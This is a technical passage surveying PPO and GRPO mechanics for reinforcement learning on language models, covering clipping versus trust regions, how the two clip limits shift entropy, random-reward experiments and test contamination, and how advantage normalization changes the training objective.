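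*Trust Region-Guided Proximal Policy Optimization* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2019) gives a simpler example with three actions that earn rewards of 1, 0.5 and −50. The policy starts with probabilities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. In the paper's simplified version of PPO, each update samples one action and moves its probability all the way to the clipping limit. After one update, the best action's expected probability falls from 0.2 to 0.176, because the 0.5-reward action is sampled more often and gains more probability each time. In experiments on this problem and one with continuous actions, about 30 percent of the runs got stuck.

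Clipping is only partly responsible. In this example, the exact policy gradient for an ordinary softmax policy also lowers the best action's probability at first. The simplified algorithm uses raw rewards, so the mediocre action always counts as good. An accurate critic would give that action a negative advantage once the −50 action became rare enough, although the best action might also be rare by then.

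Su and colleagues bound the error that such effects can cause in a more complete version of PPO, with a critic that learns from observed returns while the actor changes. Their bound on the actor's average squared gradient includes a clipping term proportional to

$$\kappa\,(1+1/\epsilon)^2,$$

where κ limits the average KL divergence between the current policy and the one that collected the batch. This term does not shrink with longer training unless κ shrinks as well. With κ held fixed, reducing ε from 0.2 to 0.1 makes it 3.4 times larger, because a narrower limit removes more gradients for the same amount of policy change.

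This is an upper limit on the error, and Su and colleagues note that the actual bias may not follow the same pattern. A narrower clipping range may also reduce κ. Their analysis uses raw advantages and assumes that the critic can represent the true values and that every relevant action keeps a minimum probability. Under those conditions, the actor's gradient approaches zero if κ and the learning rates shrink at suitable speeds and the batches grow.

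### Why clipping is not a trust region

A trust region is a set of policies close to the old one, and an update has to stay inside it. TRPO enforces this by limiting the average KL divergence, but clipping sets no such limit. Clipping removes the incentive to move a sampled action's ratio further, but other samples, shared network parameters or the optimizer's momentum can still move that ratio.

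Clipping also doesn't limit the size of a single gradient step. Hsu and colleagues trained a policy with continuous actions on a problem with a narrow peak of high reward and only noise elsewhere. The policy quickly concentrated on the peak, then drifted away after about ten iterations. When a Gaussian policy is narrow, a single unusual action can push it far off the peak. If a step carries the ratio past the limit in the direction that the advantage favors, that sample's gradient becomes zero and no longer helps bring the policy back. A KL penalty would pull the policy back more strongly the further it had moved.

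Colletti and Holzinger (2026), in *KLip-PPO*, argue that clipping is itself a KL penalty, with a separate coefficient for each sample. Their surrogate is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\rho\hat A + \beta\log\pi(a \mid s)\big],$$

where β is $-\rho\hat A$ for samples that clipping removes and zero for all others. Each sample's gradient then matches the clipped one exactly, except where a ratio lies right on the limit. The match follows from the choice of β, since this value cancels the sample's gradient. The code recalculates β at every step and treats it as a constant when taking the gradient. For samples with a positive advantage β is negative, whereas an ordinary KL penalty in this form would have a positive coefficient. The result is useful for designing alternatives, but it doesn't show that clipping keeps the policy close to the old one.

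Colletti and Holzinger also compared clipping with ordinary KL penalties, which use one coefficient for all samples. Each method trained for a million steps with five seeds. The average returns on three simulated robots were:

| Robot | Clipping | Fixed KL penalty | Adaptive KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant (four legs) | 2,193 | 16 | 159 |
| Humanoid | 660 | 342 | 553 |
| Walker2d (two legs) | 3,717 | 3,995 | 3,639 |

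The penalty settings were chosen on other tasks, so a coefficient tuned for Ant might have done better. Still, the Ant results are hard to explain with mirror learning alone. Kuba and colleagues attribute the poor results of adaptive KL penalties to abrupt changes in the coefficient, which violate their theorem's conditions. A fixed penalty satisfies those conditions but did even worse on Ant. A guarantee about exact updates is therefore a poor way to predict which method will learn faster in practice.

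### Rare and common actions

Because clipping limits the ratio of new to old probability, it allows larger absolute changes to common actions than to rare ones. With ε = 0.2, an action with probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before clipping removes its gradient, while one with probability 0.5 can rise to 0.6. If each batch raised the rare action's probability exactly to the limit, it would take 22 batches to reach 0.5.

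This matters more for language models, which choose among very many tokens. Qi and colleagues compare a token whose probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01 with one whose probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80. The first token's ratio is 100, far past the limit, although its probability rose by only about 0.01. The second token's ratio is 0.81, within the limit, although its probability fell by 0.19.

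Their alternative, DPPO (divergence proximal policy optimization), measures how much the probabilities themselves have changed. It removes a sample's gradient only if this change exceeds a limit and the sample would push its ratio further from 1. The simplest version uses the change in the sampled token's probability, $|\pi(a \mid s) - \pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)|$. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026) writes this version as ordinary PPO clipping with ε divided by the token's old probability. With a limit of 0.1, a token's probability can rise from 0.01 to 0.11, but can fall from 0.99 only to 0.89.

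Qi and colleagues tested whether clipping holds back rare tokens by training a 1.7-billion-parameter language model with clipping turned off for tokens with a probability below 0.1. The model learned substantially faster. Removing only the lower limit sped up learning at first, but the policy's entropy later collapsed and the reward fell. Removing only the upper limit kept entropy high but didn't speed up learning much, and removing both limits worked best.

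They also looked for the updates that make training unstable, using 1,460 math problems that the initial model could already solve. Training without any limit eventually collapsed. It became stable when they blocked only the updates that lowered a token's probability further after it had already fallen by at least 0.5, which were no more than 0.5 percent of all updates. A few large changes to high-probability tokens therefore seem to cause much of the instability, and a ratio limit is worst at catching these.

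In five larger experiments with models of 8 and 30 billion parameters, DPPO learned faster than GRPO with clipping and reached better final results on math problems. The GRPO runs already included one common fix for rare tokens, a higher upper clipping limit than standard PPO's. Measuring the change across the 20 most likely tokens gave about the same results as using only the sampled token.

Later work questions other parts of DPPO's rule. *Predictive Divergence Masks for LLM RL* (2026) examines whether a ratio moving away from 1 reliably shows that the whole distribution is moving away from the old one, and derives a different test. *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that DPPO applies the same limit at every position in a response.

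### What happens without clipping

Early studies on simulated robots found that clipping mattered less than its prominence suggested. According to Colletti and Holzinger's summary, Ilyas and colleagues (2018) found that other details of the code kept the policy close to the old one, and Engstrom and colleagues (2020) found that such details explained most of PPO's improvement over TRPO.

*On Proximal Policy Optimization's Heavy-tailed Gradients* (Garg, Zhanson et al., 2021) tested PPO without ratio clipping or limits on the critic's changes and the gradient's size. With a small learning rate, the policy still stayed close to the old one but performed worse. More passes over each batch made training less stable, because a few samples developed extreme ratios and dominated the average gradient.

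They then split each minibatch into blocks and combined the blocks' gradients with a geometric median, which is less sensitive to extreme values than an average. Without any clipping, this method performed nearly as well as full PPO on seven of eight simulated robotics tasks. This suggests that clipping helps on these tasks mainly by limiting the influence of extreme samples.

Tan and colleagues kept clipping but changed the step size separately. They multiplied the total change that PPO made to the network on each batch by a constant before collecting new data. This improved results by 5 to 10 percent over a heavily tuned PPO on two of three sets of tasks. A wider clipping range (a larger ε) would also allow larger steps, but it would make their direction less reliable, so changing ε affects more than the step size.

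For language models, Çağatan, Akgün and colleagues (2026), in *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models*, replaced clipping with a smooth penalty. Their method, CFPO, maximizes

$$\rho\hat A - \frac{|\hat A|}{2\epsilon}(\rho-1)^2.$$

For a single sample, CFPO's maximum is at a ratio of 1 + ε or 1 − ε, the same as the clipping limits. Noisy advantages move the maximum closer to 1. For the action that has an advantage of +11 one time in ten and −1 otherwise, the mean advantage is 0.2 and the mean absolute advantage is 2. With ε = 0.2, CFPO's maximum is at a ratio of 1.02, while the clipped surrogate's is at 1.2. CFPO still penalizes changes in the ratio. *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (2026) notes that SPO, the method CFPO is based on, shares this feature with PPO, so the unequal treatment of rare and common tokens remains.

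Çağatan and colleagues trained 80 models on math problems with varying amounts of data reuse, comparing GRPO, which uses clipping, with CFPO, which uses a penalty instead. With one update per batch, clipping and the penalty are equivalent. GRPO became unstable at about eight passes over each batch and collapsed in most configurations by 16. CFPO learned more slowly at first but stayed stable longer, and its accuracy matched GRPO's.

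The resulting policies differed more when Çağatan and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on a learned measure of human preferences. On a benchmark that compares answers with those of another model, the clipped method won 18.2 percent of comparisons and CFPO won 17.1 percent. After a correction for answer length, the scores were 7.3 percent for the clipped method and 11.3 percent for CFPO, so the model trained with clipping depended more on long answers. CFPO also preserved more of the model's earlier ability to follow precise instructions. The same pattern could appear if CFPO had only moved the model less far along the same path, and comparing the two methods at equal distance from the starting model would help to test this.

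## Can clipping shape a policy when the reward carries no information?

Clipping can make a language model's outputs less varied even when a coin flip decides every reward. Researchers disagree about whether it can also make the answers more accurate. Accuracy has risen in some runs with clipping switched off, so clipping is probably not the main cause of the gains.

### Why train on random rewards?

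Suppose GRPO samples 16 responses to a math problem and flips a coin to give each one a reward of 1 or 0. It then subtracts the group's mean reward. The resulting advantage $A$ averages zero and has nothing to do with the response $y$ to the prompt $x$, so the expected policy gradient is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[A\,\nabla\log\pi(y \mid x)\big] = \mathbb{E}[A]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\log\pi(y \mid x)\big] = 0.$$

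Every policy has an expected return of 0.5 here, and an accurate critic without discounting would predict 0.5 at every token, before and after training. If training changes the policy in a consistent direction, the cause must be the update rule, and any other change is due to chance.

If a model usually answers correctly, most of the responses that random rewards reinforce are correct. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) points out that this can't explain an improvement once the group mean is subtracted, because most of the responses that get a negative advantage are correct too.

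Even without clipping, entropy can drift slightly because the effects of random policy changes on entropy don't cancel out. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li et al., 2025) calculates this drift for a simplified update. With two actions, entropy falls on average if both have a probability above 0.176, and rises otherwise. A robot that turns right at the junction with probability 0.25 would become less random on average, while one that does so with probability 0.1 would become more random. The drift scales with the square of the step size.

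### How the two limits change entropy

PPO uses one ε for both clipping limits, but code can set them separately, at $1-\epsilon_{\text{low}}$ and $1+\epsilon_{\text{high}}$. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, derived the effect of each limit on entropy. Their simplest result is for the natural policy gradient, which measures the size of a step by how much the policy changes. With random rewards, one small step changes the entropy in a state by about

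$$\Delta H \approx k\Big[\,p_{\text{low}}\big(\mathbb{E}[-\ln\pi \mid \text{low}] - H\big) \;-\; p_{\text{high}}\big(\mathbb{E}[-\ln\pi \mid \text{high}] - H\big)\Big].$$

Here $p_{\text{low}}$ is the current probability of choosing a token whose ratio has fallen below the lower limit, and $p_{\text{high}}$ is the corresponding probability for tokens above the upper limit. The expectations average $-\ln\pi$ over those tokens. The positive constant $k$ combines the step size, the size of the advantages and how often the state occurs. Since $H$ is the average of $-\ln\pi$ over all tokens, each difference is positive when the clipped tokens are rarer than average. In that case, the lower limit raises entropy and the upper limit reduces it.

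Once a token's probability moves past either clipping limit, only samples that push it back toward its old value contribute to the gradient. The upper limit therefore stops rare tokens from becoming common by chance, and the lower limit stops them from disappearing.

For example, suppose the policy chooses between two tokens, and the rarer one had a probability of 0.04 when the batch was collected. If that probability has since risen to 0.06, the upper limit contributes −0.155$k$ to the entropy change. If it has fallen to 0.02, the lower limit contributes +0.076$k$. The upper limit has about twice the effect because the formula weights each token by its current probability, which is higher for a token that has risen. This may be one reason equal limits reduced entropy overall in the experiments.

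Informative rewards add a third term, proportional to $\mathbb{E}[A(-\ln\pi - H)]$. This term is negative when the tokens that earn more reward are already common, so successful training often reduces entropy even without clipping.

### When the signs hold

The signs depend on which tokens reach the clipping limits. Park and colleagues proved them for a tabular softmax policy after a single update on one sampled token, provided that token dominates the distribution. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, its probability must be at least about 0.986 to meet their condition.

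Language models often come close to this. In a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model answering grade-school math problems, the top token had a probability of at least 0.99 at 63 percent of positions before training and 86 percent after 360 steps. But the theorem doesn't cover the positions where the model is unsure what to write next, and these contribute most of the entropy.

As a control, Park and colleagues trained a network with random initial weights, which sampled tokens almost uniformly. Its entropy changed by less than 0.0001 over 30 passes through the data. The formula predicts this, because no token in a uniform distribution is rarer than average.

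Entropy fell steadily when pretrained Qwen (1.5 billion parameters) and Llama (1 billion parameters) models were trained on random rewards with both clipping limits at 0.2. It also fell in a pretrained OLMo model with both limits at 0.1. Rewards drawn with other probabilities, or from a normal distribution, gave the same result. Widening the upper limit raised entropy, and widening the lower limit reduced it.

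In the most direct test, which used correct rewards and an ordinary optimizer, Park and colleagues gave a Qwen model one update on a batch and copied its complete training state. From that copy, they ran the second update with no clipping limits, with each limit alone, and with both. On average, adding the lower limit alone raised entropy by 0.0005, and adding the upper limit alone reduced it by 0.0016. Each limit changed entropy in the same direction when the other was already active. Everything else was identical, so the limits must have caused these differences, although the test covers only a single update.

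### An entropy control outside the reward

The two clipping limits can therefore control entropy without an entropy term in the reward, the actor's loss or the critic's target. A change in entropy would affect the predictions of a critic that predicts return only if it changed the rewards the policy earned.

Controlling entropy through clipping is less predictable than using an entropy bonus. A bonus's coefficient sets how much reward the objective will trade for entropy, whereas the effect of clipping limits depends on other training settings. The limits normally do nothing with one gradient step per batch, and their effect grows with more steps or a higher learning rate. Park and colleagues tried 15 combinations of limits on the 3-billion-parameter model. Entropy mostly changed gradually with the limits, but it grew uncontrollably in every combination with $\epsilon_{\text{low}}$ at 0.1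 and in none with it at 0.15.

DAPO, a 2025 variant of GRPO, sets its upper clipping limit farther from 1 than its lower limit. Its developers found that this reduced entropy collapse, in which a model becomes nearly deterministic and stops trying new approaches. A small difference in the upper limit can compound over many batches. If every batch raised a token's probability exactly to the limit, ten batches would take it from 0.01 to 0.06 with $\epsilon_{\text{high}}$ = 0.2, and to 0.14 with $\epsilon_{\text{high}}$ = 0.3. Many later methods raised the upper limit but left the lower one unchanged. Qi and colleagues saw entropy collapse after removing only the lower limit for rare tokens, which is consistent with this account.

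Park and colleagues also removed each limit while training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with correct rewards. The averages over four math benchmarks and three runs were:

| Clipping | Problems solved at least once in 32 tries | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Both limits at 0.2 | 53.5% | 38.0% |
| No lower limit | 50.2% | 35.6% |
| No upper limit | 58.5% | 38.2% |

Removing the upper limit increased the number of problems the model could sometimes solve but barely changed average accuracy. The standard deviation across runs in the first column was 2.6 to 4.7 points, so the drop from removing the lower limit could be noise.

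### Random rewards that raised test scores

In June 2025, Shao and colleagues reported that random rewards had made a model more accurate. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialized in mathematics, with GRPO and coin-flip rewards. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points from 49.4 percent, compared with 29.1 points when the rewards were correct. Llama and OLMo models gained little from random rewards or got worse.

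Shao and colleagues traced part of the gain to a habit they call code reasoning. Before training, the model wrote Python code in 65 percent of its answers, although it could not run the code. It was right 61 percent of the time with code and 28 percent without. Random rewards raised the share of answers with code to over 90 percent. If accuracy with and without code had stayed the same, this shift would account for about half of the gain. Making the untrained model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15 points, while the same opening lowered a Llama model's score by 22.

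The researchers removed clipping in three ways to test whether it caused the improvement. They switched it off in the code in one setup, and in the other two they changed the batch sizes so that each batch got only one gradient step. The run with clipping gained about 21 points and used more code, while the runs without it showed no reliable improvement over 650 steps. But unclipped runs with other random seeds varied widely, and some improved substantially.

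Shao and colleagues left the exact mechanism to future work in the first version of their paper. In the abstract of their February 2026 revision, they present clipping as the explanation, saying it strengthens behavior that was already likely before training, even when rewards are random.

The starting score is also in question. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a note by the same team, reports that an irrelevant prompt raised the untrained model's score by 19.4 points, almost as much as training on random rewards did. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the scores in this and similar papers with official or standardized evaluations and found discrepancies. Some of the gain from training may therefore come from learning to answer in a suitable format.

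### Had the model seen the test?

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected that Qwen had seen the test problems during pretraining. They gave models the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 problem and asked them to complete it. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6 percent of cases and gave the right answer in 53.6 percent. For a Llama model, the figures were 3.8 and 2.4 percent. On a benchmark published after Qwen's release, Qwen completed no problems word for word and answered 2 percent correctly.

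Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have memorized. Qwen improved steadily with correct rewards, but training with random rewards was unstable and brought no reliable gain. They concluded that memorization was the main cause of the MATH-500 result.

They also suggested how clipping could help a model retrieve memorized answers. With ε = 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.85 has an upper limit of 1.02, which it can never reach. Its probability can still fall below the lower limit of 0.68, where only samples that push it back up contribute to the gradient. Clipping therefore resists only large falls in the token's probability, which favors a memorized answer made of such tokens. At a probability of 0.5, the limits are 0.4 and 0.6, and both can take effect. In this account the lower limit reduces entropy, the reverse of Park and colleagues' result,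 because the clipped token is a high-probability one.

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) gives further evidence of memorization. During training on uninformative rewards, a contaminated Qwen model became better at predicting the test answers but worse at predicting the questions. Training that improved the model's general understanding of the problems would be unlikely to produce this pattern.

### Does clipping supply a learning signal?

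In December 2025, Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with Shao and colleagues' hyperparameters, running Qwen2.5-Math-7B several times with and without clipping. Accuracy on MATH-500 often improved without clipping and sometimes fell with it. Entropy fell in the clipped runs and rose in the unclipped ones, so accuracy could improve whether entropy rose or fell. Chen and colleagues concluded that clipping makes the policy less random but doesn't teach it anything about the task.

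They also derived a bound to support this conclusion. Clipping affected only about 0.1 percent of tokens, and at these settings the ordinary part of the surrogate is on average at least 17 times as large as the correction from the upper limit. But this comparison of sizes can't rule out a learning signal, so the unclipped runs are better evidence. With random rewards, the ordinary part is mostly noise, which partly cancels across responses, so its total grows only with the square root of their number. The total from a consistent bias grows in proportion to the number of responses, so a bias 17 times smaller would equal the noise after about 290 independent responses.

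Chen and colleagues also found gains outside the Qwen-Math family. A Llama model trained on the outputs of a stronger reasoning model improved with clipping. Without clipping, its accuracy rose from 65.6 to 76.6 percent within 100 steps, then dropped sharply when the gradients exploded around step 150. A smaller Qwen-Math model gained much less, even though it may also have been trained on the test problems, so contamination alone doesn't guarantee a large gain. But contamination may still have contributed to the Llama model's gains, because both the original Llama model and the stronger reasoning model showed signs of having been trained on MATH-500.

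Their own explanation is that random rewards do less damage to stronger models. If $n$ of the $G$ responses in a group are correct, random rewards take away an average of

$$\frac{n(G-n)}{G}$$

from the total advantage that correct rewards would have given to the correct responses. In a group of 16, this is 4 when 8 responses are correct and 1.75 when 14 are. However, it is also 1.75 when only 2 are correct. The amount taken away always equals the whole advantage that correct rewards would have provided, so correct responses get no net push on average, however strong the model is. This can explain why a strong model's accuracy fluctuates less, but not why it should rise.

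### Chance and what the model can already do

The strongest evidence against memorization as a complete explanation comes from *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which trained two saved versions of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model on newly generated arithmetic problems. One version was saved at the end of pretraining, and the other had been trained on a further 5 billion tokens from a more selective data mixture.

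In one experiment, both versions trained on exactly the same responses with the same random rewards, 16 times for each set of responses:

| Source of the responses | Average gain, earlier version | Average gain, later version |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | 0.6 points | 4.5 points |
| Later version | 2.9 points | 13.7 points |

The later version gained more from either set of responses, so the gain from random updates depends on something in the model itself, not only on the quality of the responses. The experiment doesn't show whether clipping was necessary, because it varied the model and the responses but not the update rule.

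The prompts mattered too. Mao and colleagues replaced the math questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a math problem and show the reasoning. The best of 32 runs raised accuracy from 20.5 to 68.5 percent. When the whole prompt was random tokens, accuracy stayed between 14.5 and 23 percent. The instruction seems to lead the model to write something like a solution, and random updates can then strengthen a useful way of writing one.

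These results also depend heavily on luck. When the later version generated its own responses during training, it gained 26.8 points on average, but four of the eight runs produced most of that gain. Across the 12 versions that had trained on the selective mixture, the average change ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and only three versions gained more than 10. A low starting score can make the average look better, since a model that starts at 13.5 percent can gain far more than it can lose.

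*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of unreliable rewards in language-model training, considers the dispute unresolved because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings. Still, clipping is the weakest of the proposed explanations for higher accuracy, since unclipped runs also improved in experiments by both Shao and Chen. Memorization probably explains much of Qwen's gain on MATH-500, but it can't explain OLMo's gains on new arithmetic problems. The results best fit the explanation that random updates sometimes strengthen an ability the model already has but seldom uses, such as recalling an answer, writing code or following the expected format. Clipping can then make the model use that ability more consistently, though it can also reinforce a bad habit in the same way.

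Results from the best run call for particular caution. The rewards contain no information about which answers are correct, but choosing a run by its test score uses that information. The average over all runs is a fairer measure of what the update rule does.

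## When does normalizing advantages change the objective?

Normalization barely affects the actor's objective when one mean and one standard deviation cover a large, well-mixed batch. Small batches can distort the objective, and so does giving each prompt its own standard deviation, as GRPO does. With right-or-wrong rewards and large groups, GRPO's actor follows the gradient of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$, where $p$ is the probability of a correct response. The group mean, which GRPO uses in place of a critic, still estimates $p$.

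### One divisor for the whole batch

Take a batch of $N$ samples with mean advantage $m$ and standard deviation σ, and suppose the loss contains only the policy term. On the first gradient step, the normalized gradient is

$$g = \frac{1}{\sigma}\Big[\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \hat A_i\,\nabla\log\pi(a_i \mid s_i) \;-\; m\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \nabla\log\pi(a_i \mid s_i)\Big].$$

Dividing by σ changes only the length of the step, as in the junction example. In practice, even the length may hardly change, because Adam, the usual optimizer, divides each gradient by a running average of its recent size, which cancels any constant factor.

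The mean acts as a baseline, but it isn't independent of the sampled action, because each sample's own advantage is one of the $N$ numbers in $m$. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, give an identity for groups of responses that holds for any batch:

$$\hat A_i - m = \frac{N-1}{N}\big(\hat A_i - m_{-i}\big),$$

where $m_{-i}$ is the mean of all the other samples. If the samples are independent, $m_{-i}$ is a proper baseline, and subtracting $m$ only makes the average gradient shorter by a factor of $1 - 1/N$. For a minibatch of 256, that is 0.4 percent.

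Steps from the same episode aren't independent, because generalized advantage estimation lets an action affect the advantages of earlier steps. With the Atari settings and an accurate critic, normalization shrinks the gradient by 0.4 percent for the first step of a 128-step segment and by about 1.9 percent for steps late in the segment. Because the shrinkage varies between steps, the direction of the update also changes slightly. Collecting twice as much data and doubling the minibatch size would halve both percentages.

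### Small and uneven minibatches

The standard deviation also depends on which samples are in the batch, and in small batches this can reverse the actor's preference. Suppose one action always earns a reward of 1, while another earns 20 one time in ten and nothing otherwise. Normalizing a minibatch of two unequal samples always gives +1 and −1, so when the minibatch contains one sample of each action, the first action gets the +1 nine times in ten. The actor learns to prefer the first action, although the second earns twice as much on average.

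Minibatches of 16 still favor the safe action on average if the policy picks the two actions equally often. About 44 percent of these minibatches contain no reward of 20, and all of those make the safe action more likely. Most of the others make it less likely, but by a smaller amount because a reward of 20 also inflates the standard deviation. With 256 samples, nearly every minibatch contains several large rewards, so the standard deviation varies much less and the better action becomes more likely.

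Normalizing within each minibatch can also reverse the direction of training when minibatches contain different situations. For example, a game might have two levels that look the same to the policy, so it presses a button with the same probability in both. Pressing gains 0.1 on the first level and loses 1 on the second. If each minibatch comes entirely from one level, 60 percent from the first and 40 percent from the second, the average effect of pressing is 0.6 × 0.1 − 0.4 × 1 = −0.34, and training on raw advantages makes pressing rarer. Normalizing within each minibatch gives both levels' advantages the same spread, so the average effect becomes proportional to 0.6 − 0.4 = +0.2 and pressing becomes more common.

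PPO code normally shuffles both levels into every minibatch, which gives them the same divisor and restores the correct direction. But a policy with memory needs its steps in order, so its minibatches usually consist of whole segments from a few copies of the environment, and these minibatches can differ more from one another.

Subtracting the mean matters more on later gradient steps, because clipping depends on each advantage's sign. At the junction, when the critic's estimate is 0.3 too low, subtracting the batch mean restores the correct advantages and moves the surrogate's peak from a right-turn probability of 0.30 back to 0.40. This is a counterexample to the argument in *SeeUPO* (Hu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) that batch normalization can't change which policy maximizes the clipped surrogate, since it only subtracts one constant and divides by another.

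In that case, the subtraction corrects a critic error. In a batch that mixes many states, it can equally reverse a correct sign. An appendix to *SeeUPO* gives an example in which a baseline from the wrong state changes a bad action's advantage from −5 to +5, and clipping then lets the action's probability rise by 20 percent when it should fall. Hu and colleagues' algorithm avoids this effect of batch normalization because it first subtracts each group's own mean, which already makes the batch mean zero.

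### Noise near the optimum

As a policy improves, its advantages should shrink, and so should its updates. Normalization removes much of this slowdown. If $p$ is now the probability of turning right at the junction and the advantages are exact, the raw gradient is $0.8\,p(1-p)$ and the normalized gradient is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. As $p$ rises from 0.25 to 0.99, the raw gradient falls from 0.15 to 0.008, while the normalized gradient falls only from 0.43 to 0.10.

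The larger steps still go in the right direction if the advantages are exact, but in practice advantages are noisy. Suppose each reward at the junction varies randomly around its mean with a standard deviation of 0.1. When the robot turns right 99 percent of the time, this noise accounts for about 61 percent of the variance in the advantages. When it turns right 99.99 percent of the time, the noise accounts for more than 99 percent of the variance, and normalization multiplies the noise by about ten.

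The amplified noise does the most harm to choices that don't affect reward. A nearly deterministic policy barely responds to noise, because the gradient of its log-probability is close to zero for the action it almost always takes. But a language model that has learned to solve a set of problems may still sample from several equally good wordings. Normalized noise shifts the probabilities of those wordings about as strongly as real differences in reward shifted the policy at the start of training.

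*Best Practice Critic Optimization*, a 2026 paper about training language models with a critic, tests this. Qi, Zhou and Lee trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the 1,460 solvable math problems from the DPPO experiments, for 1,500 rounds of 1,024 responses each. A sound method should bring the reward on such a small set close to 100 percent. The researchers first stabilized training in other ways, including limiting the critic's output to the range of possible rewards, then compared runs with and without batch normalization of the advantages.

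Both versions reached similar training rewards, but the one without normalization overfit less, as measured by accuracy on AIME 2025, a set of competition problems outside the training data. The raw advantages stayed small throughout, while the normalized ones spread over an increasingly wide range. Rare failures can explain this widening. If 1 percent of responses fail and the critic predicts the same value for every response, each failure gets a normalized advantage of about −10.

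The effect was weaker on a larger set of about 40,300 problems. Adding normalization back made the advantages grow less than on the smaller set, and leaving it out brought only modest gains. According to the paper, this is because training had not yet converged, which fits the idea that normalization does harm late in training. Comparisons with 30-billion-parameter models also favored the new method, but they changed both the critic's output range and the normalization, so they can't show how much normalization contributed.

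Hu and colleagues found the opposite when they trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model to use software tools over several turns. The average success rates were:

| Normalization | AppWorld | BFCL v4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.9% | 54.3% | 47.1% |
| Separate for each prompt | 62.4% | 58.2% | 60.3% |
| Whole batch | 63.6% | 58.0% | 60.8% |

Here the model was still far from solving its tasks, so there was more real signal to amplify. The table gives one score per setting, with no spread across runs, and most of the difference comes from one benchmark. The runs also included a small KL penalty, which has more relative weight when the advantages are smaller, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of step length.

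Earlier work was mixed too. *The Mirage of Action-Dependent Baselines in Reinforcement Learning* (Tucker, Bhupatiraju and colleagues, 2018) found that the code for one published method normalized only part of its gradient estimate, which introduced a bias. Wijmans, Kadian and colleagues (2020) trained agents to navigate simulated buildings in *DD-PPO* and left their advantages unnormalized because normalization made training unstable. *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning* (Adkins, Bowling and White, 2024) compared several kinds of normalization in PPO over about 4.3 million runs and concluded that some apparent improvements may come from heavier reliance on tuning for each environment. Advantage normalization could easily have this effect, since it rescales the actor's steps and so changes which learning rates work.

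### A separate divisor for each prompt

GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards within one prompt's group of responses. If a response to prompt $x$ is correct with probability $p$ and earns a reward $R$ of 1 or 0, the mean reward is $p$ and the variance is $p(1-p)$. In a very large group, the average gradient for that prompt is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{R - p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}\,\nabla\log\pi(y \mid x)\right] = \frac{\nabla p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \nabla\,\big(2\arcsin\sqrt{p}\big).$$

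The first step uses the policy gradient theorem with $p$ as the baseline. The second uses the chain rule and the fact that the derivative of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ with respect to $p$ is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Davis and Recht (2025) derive this objective in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, and Bay and Yearick credit Thrampoulidis and colleagues with the same result.

For a single prompt, dividing the advantages by their standard deviation changes only the length of the step. With many prompts, each one has a different divisor, and the objective becomes the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ instead of the average of $p$, where $p$ is a prompt's success rate. *ResT* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the normalized gradient as an unbiased estimate of the gradient of expected return. But normalization divides that gradient by the standard deviation, so averaging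 over prompts of different difficulty can change its direction.

Suppose the training set has two equally common prompts, one with $p = 0.02$ and one with $p = 0.50$, and a small model can learn only one of two improvements: raising the first prompt to 0.08 or the second to 0.60. The first improvement gains more on the arcsine scale (0.29 versus 0.20), but the second gives higher average success (0.31 versus 0.29). The arcsine objective is therefore higher after the first, even though average success is lower. If the model learns the first, its group means will average 0.29, which is an accurate estimate of success but doesn't show that the objective favored this improvement.

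Nearly solved prompts get the same extra weight as nearly unsolved ones, since the scale is symmetric around 0.5. Davis and Recht also work out the objectives behind other ways of weighting responses:

| Method | Objective per prompt | 0.02 → 0.08 | 0.50 → 0.60 | 0.92 → 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract the mean only | $p$ | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Also divide by the standard deviation (GRPO) | $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
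| Divide by the variance instead | $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ | 1.45 | 0.41 | 1.45 |
| Train only on correct responses | $\ln p$ | 1.39 | 0.18 | 0.06 |

The values are comparable only within a row, because each objective has its own units. The last row applies when the code keeps sampling until it has a fixed number of correct responses.

A prompt that the model rarely solves also has a small gradient $\nabla p$, so the extra weight doesn't necessarily make hard prompts dominate training. If each prompt has one parameter of its own, as the junction does, the raw gradient is $p(1-p)$, which is 19 percent as large at $p = 0.05$ as at $p = 0.5$. GRPO's division raises this to 44 percent.

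All the objectives in the table increase with $p$, so a model that answered every prompt correctly would maximize all of them. Davis and Recht emphasize this and compare choosing an objective to choosing between two standard loss functions for classifiers, which often lead to similar results. They see no reason to prefer any of the transformed objectives over $p$. The choice can affect the final policy when a model's limited capacity means that improving on some prompts makes it worse on others, or when training stops before the model has learned everything it could.

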